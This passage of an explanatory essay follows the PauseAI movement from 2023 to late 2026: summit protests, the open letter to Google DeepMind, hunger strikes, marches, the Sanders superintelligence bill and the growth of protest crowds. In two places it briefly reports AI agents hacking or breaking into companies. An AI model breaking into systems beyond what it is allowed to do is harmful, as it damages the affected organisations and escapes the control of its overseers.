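PauseAI held an international day of protest on 21 October 2023, before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It protested again at Bletchley on the opening day. PauseAI's October announcement (2023) called the summit a unique chance to take the first steps towards international regulation. But Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for the prime minister, had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". Meindertsma praised Britain for taking the lead but complained that it lacked urgency. The summit did not lead to a pause. It was the meeting PauseAI had asked for in May, but PauseAI's lunchtime protest in Brussels is unlikely to be why the British government held it.

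Summits still suited the group. A treaty needs several governments to agree, and a summit brings their ministers together on a date that protesters know months in advance, with many journalists present. Summits also suit a movement with a few members in each of many countries, because protests of a dozen people, which are easy to ignore in a single city, can claim to be an international protest when they take place in thirteen countries.

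PauseAI coordinated protests in that many countries in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, including the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. According to PauseAI, the protests around the Paris summit in February 2025 were larger and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its record of both rounds lists the countries but not the crowd sizes. Miller (2026) wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that the British group's largest protest before mid-2025 had drawn fewer than 50 people.

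Neither summit brought a pause closer. When India hosted the next one in February 2026, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers.

### Google DeepMind and the politicians' letter

The companies' promises in Seoul at least gave PauseAI something to hold them to. In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. They accused the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the risk assessment it had promised. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to London that month for PauseCon, the group's first training conference, so probably many of the protesters were already committed activists.

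PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. More than 60 British politicians signed it. *TIME* first reported the story in August and established that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

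This is the best evidence that PauseAI has changed a company's behavior. The demand was specific, and Google could meet it easily without giving up a principle. But Google may have planned to grant access anyway, or bad press or the institute's own requests could have persuaded it. Early access for testers is also far less than a pause.

The letter helped PauseAI UK in Parliament too. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke in a debate on AI safety in December 2025. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches.

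### Lawful protest, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI gets police permission for its protests where it needs to and asks protesters to follow a code of conduct. It described its February 2026 demonstration at the European Parliament as "peaceful, lawful, and authorized". Miller's main reason for this approach is that he wants PauseAI to appeal to people who are not very political, and many members had never campaigned for anything before. The group therefore uses a more measured tone than most protest groups. Another reason is that politicians are more likely to sign a letter from a group whose members do not get arrested.

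PauseAI has another reason to be strict about violence. It tells people that a few companies may be about to kill everyone, and someone who believes that could decide that attacking the companies is self-defence.

Stop AI, the separate group that Sherman also promoted, is more confrontational than PauseAI. It wants a permanent ban on AGI, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. These protests are non-violent, but outsiders do not always distinguish between the two groups. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both faced questions after an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026.

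The hunger strikers of September 2025 broke no law, but they risked their own health, which PauseAI does not ask of its volunteers. Two of them, Michael and Dennis, spoke to Sherman from outside DeepMind's London headquarters for an episode released on 10 September, according to Play Podcasts. A hunger striker in San Francisco had inspired them. They wanted frontier development to pause and Hassabis to commit publicly to slowing down. By February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle. This fell short of a commitment, and it requires nothing of him while his rivals continue development.

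Another campaign, Stop the AI Race, tries to solve that problem by asking the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, marched for this in San Francisco in March 2026, going from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. A second march followed on 11 July. The writer Robin Sloan joined it because the demand was so precise, and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. A chief executive could accept the demand without slowing down, since no company has to pause until every rival has agreed. Still, public promises from all of them would make it harder for each to blame the race on the others.

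### New leadership and the gathering in Brussels

By January 2026 Meindertsma no longer ran PauseAI Global day to day. Maxime Fournes had become its chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board. Sherman interviewed Fournes in an episode released on 31 January. According to the notes to The AI Risk Network's *Can't We Just Pause AI?*, they discussed burnout among campaigners, why regulation fails without enforcement and public pressure, and why even small protests matter. Fournes also wanted the movement to talk about lost jobs, young people's mental health and data centres to get people interested in extinction risk.

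PauseAI was becoming a federation of legally separate national groups that raise their own money. PauseAI US was already fully independent. The change put the British group's funding at risk. Miller wrote on 5 June that the group cost about £100,000 a year to run and that PauseAI Global could pay only until the end of the month. Within a week, his appeal had raised about £5,000. According to the notes to a March episode of Sherman's show, technology companies spend $400,000 a day on lobbying. PauseAI UK's annual budget would cover less than half a day of that.

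The second PauseCon took place in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026. Two days of training preceded a public conference in the European Parliament, where the speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, a main architect of the EU's AI Act. Benifei argued that the EU could extend the Act's code of practice to models that companies use only internally. That would address part of Meindertsma's worry that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. The volunteers then protested outside, around a large black box that stood for the opacity of frontier AI.

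PauseAI US planned its own conference in Washington for 11 to 14 April, where volunteers would learn to lobby and then meet the staff of their members of Congress, according to PauseAI US's *PauseCon US*. One attendee's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, praises local organisers who kept going back to their representatives. The attendee found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected.

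### Extinction or present harms?

Sherman went to Brussels in a gloomy mood. He told the volunteers that nothing was working fast enough or on the scale they needed, according to the notes to The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026). He then debated Max Winga, who was by then at ControlAI, on whether to talk about extinction directly or start with the harms people already see.

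Sherman's preferred strategy depends heavily on present harms. Like Peter Sparber, the former tobacco strategist, he argued that laws and treaties alone will not save us and that unsafe AI has to become bad for business. Local opposition to data centres can help, because delays cost companies money.

This is a reasonable criticism of a campaign that puts all its effort into one treaty, but Sparber's approach does not replace the treaty. Liability, one of Sparber's main tools, depends on laws and courts. A company that cannot build in Virginia may build in Texas, and a lawsuit will not stop a government's own project. PauseAI UK has adopted part of the approach. In 2026 it began campaigning for a British AI liability bill, which Miller considered the most useful law the country could realistically pass soon.

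Some evidence supports starting with present harms. In March 2026 Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a group of communications professionals working on AI risk, told Sherman that people were searching online for AI and jobs, children or suicide much more than for AI and extinction. Trippenbach thought "this isn't fair" might persuade more people than a warning that everyone will die. The risk is that a government responds to a campaign about jobs with a jobs policy, such as paying for retraining, that satisfies most of the marchers but lets companies carry on building superintelligence.

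Miller responds by treating the harms as one spectrum that gets worse as AI becomes more powerful. PauseAI UK will talk about automation or killer robots with people who find extinction hard to imagine, but it keeps its focus on human-level and superhuman AI. He thinks the name helps, because a group called PauseAI can't easily drop its main demand.

The London march on 28 February, five days after PauseCon, combined both messages. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms, and others. More than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta and asked chief executives to publicly support a pause. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Miller said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so PauseAI's contingent may have been only about half the crowd.

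### The surge in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) explains that this figure prompted a protest outside Downing Street. Foot's article on the same protest, held on 15 September, gives 10% "by the end of the decade", which is about six years earlier than Hubinger's timeframe.

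Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. News of AI agents hacking companies had also helped. Miller said that after three years of steady growth, everything had changed in a week. This counts against the view that talking about extinction puts people off. Who was talking may have made the difference, since a researcher who gives up a job at Anthropic is harder to dismiss than a protester with a placard.

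Attendance at protests grew more slowly than the mailing list. PauseAI's Berlin rally that month was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside a technology conference in the city on 17 September.

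Larger organisations were joining in by October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among its partners, but not PauseAI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the walkout's supporters rallied in several American cities on 20 October, including outside OpenAI, and called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for better regulation from Congress.

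PauseAI returned to Berlin on 1 November, the day before a German government summit on digital policy. About 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate asked Germany to start negotiating an international AI agreement with the rest of the EU and partners such as Britain. By then the German group had 15 local branches and the support of 153 professors, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

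On 21 November about 1,000 people joined what PauseAI described as its largest rally so far. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that they demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. On 5 December hundreds marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised that march. Some placards called for stopping AI, but Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for regulation and democratic oversight, and its complaints are about surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environment.

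### How far governments have moved

The bill closest to PauseAI's demand in any legislature is the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

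The bill's pause would end once the rules exist, even if developers had not met PauseAI's condition of showing that their systems are safe. If officials wrote the rules quickly, companies could resume training within months without having solved any safety problems. The permanent ban would then be the main safeguard, but it would be hard to apply. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Greenberg objected that intelligence is not a single quantity, and a court applying the ban would have to decide which abilities count. Regulators might also be unable to tell whether a model meets the definition until somebody has trained it.

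The bill does not depend on China or any other country acting, which fits Elmore's position better than PauseAI Global's. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

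Britain has proposed something broader and much weaker. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal would not halt training or limit computing power. Independent checks could be the start of an inspection system, but a country could sign up to all four aims and still let its companies train larger models. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham also indicated the international principles should come before a British AI bill.

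### Large majorities and small crowds

PauseAI's supporters often point out that the public agrees with them. In October 2023 the pollster YouGov, working with ControlAI, surveyed people in Britain and found that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). In Brussels, Sherman put public support at 80%.

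Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so 60% is about 33 million people. The London march in February 2026 drew one in every 110,000 of them.

Part of the explanation is that answering a poll takes almost no effort, while a march takes up a Saturday and one extra marcher makes almost no difference. But this is true of every cause, and some still draw large crowds. With AI, people can also favour a ban on superintelligence without expecting anyone to build it soon. Benjamin Schmidt, who leads PauseAI in Germany, thought as a computer science student that superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. He changed his mind after working with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, and gave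 up his doctorate to campaign.

The September surge fits this explanation. The Anthropic warnings gave people a reason to think the danger was close, and far more signed up than three years of protests had attracted. Most still did not come to a rally, so believing in the danger is evidently not enough to make most people attend one either.

### Did the protests change anything?

*Go Mobilize* (2023) draws lessons from the protests against genetically modified crops and concludes that a pause on AI would be hard to win in the short run, mainly because AI protesters had no political allies. They had gained some by late 2026, when PauseAI UK had its 63 signatories, a leading author of the EU's AI Act had spoken at a PauseAI conference, and an American senator had proposed a pause.

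It is much harder to show that protesters won these allies. The evidence is strongest for the British politicians, because PauseAI UK wrote the letter they signed. Sanders and Burnham acted after a year in which AI became more capable, agents broke into companies and industry leaders asked for regulation. Either man might have done the same if PauseAI had never existed.

Miller expects progress in AI to frighten people, and he sees PauseAI's job as giving them a group to join. The events of September support him on both counts, since the warnings came from inside Anthropic and PauseAI UK was there to sign people up. He doesn't claim that protests are the main thing that persuades people, but on this view a protest of 60 people is worth holding even if no minister notices, because it trains the people who will organise the next one.

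The campaign may not grow quickly enough. Miller estimates, very roughly, that PauseAI UK's protests double in size every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that rate predicts about 720 by late November, so PauseAI's rally of 1,000 was ahead of it. But in one of Miller's scenarios for winning a pause, a million people march on Westminster. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, until the autumn of 2032. A commenter on *One Year of PauseAI UK* raised the same problem with Miller's other scenario, a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, which would also take about six years at that rate. Sherman, who told Roher that doom was likely within two to five years, would consider that too late. Miller's march scenario avoids the problem only by assuming that a serious but survivable AI disaster brings out the crowd much sooner.
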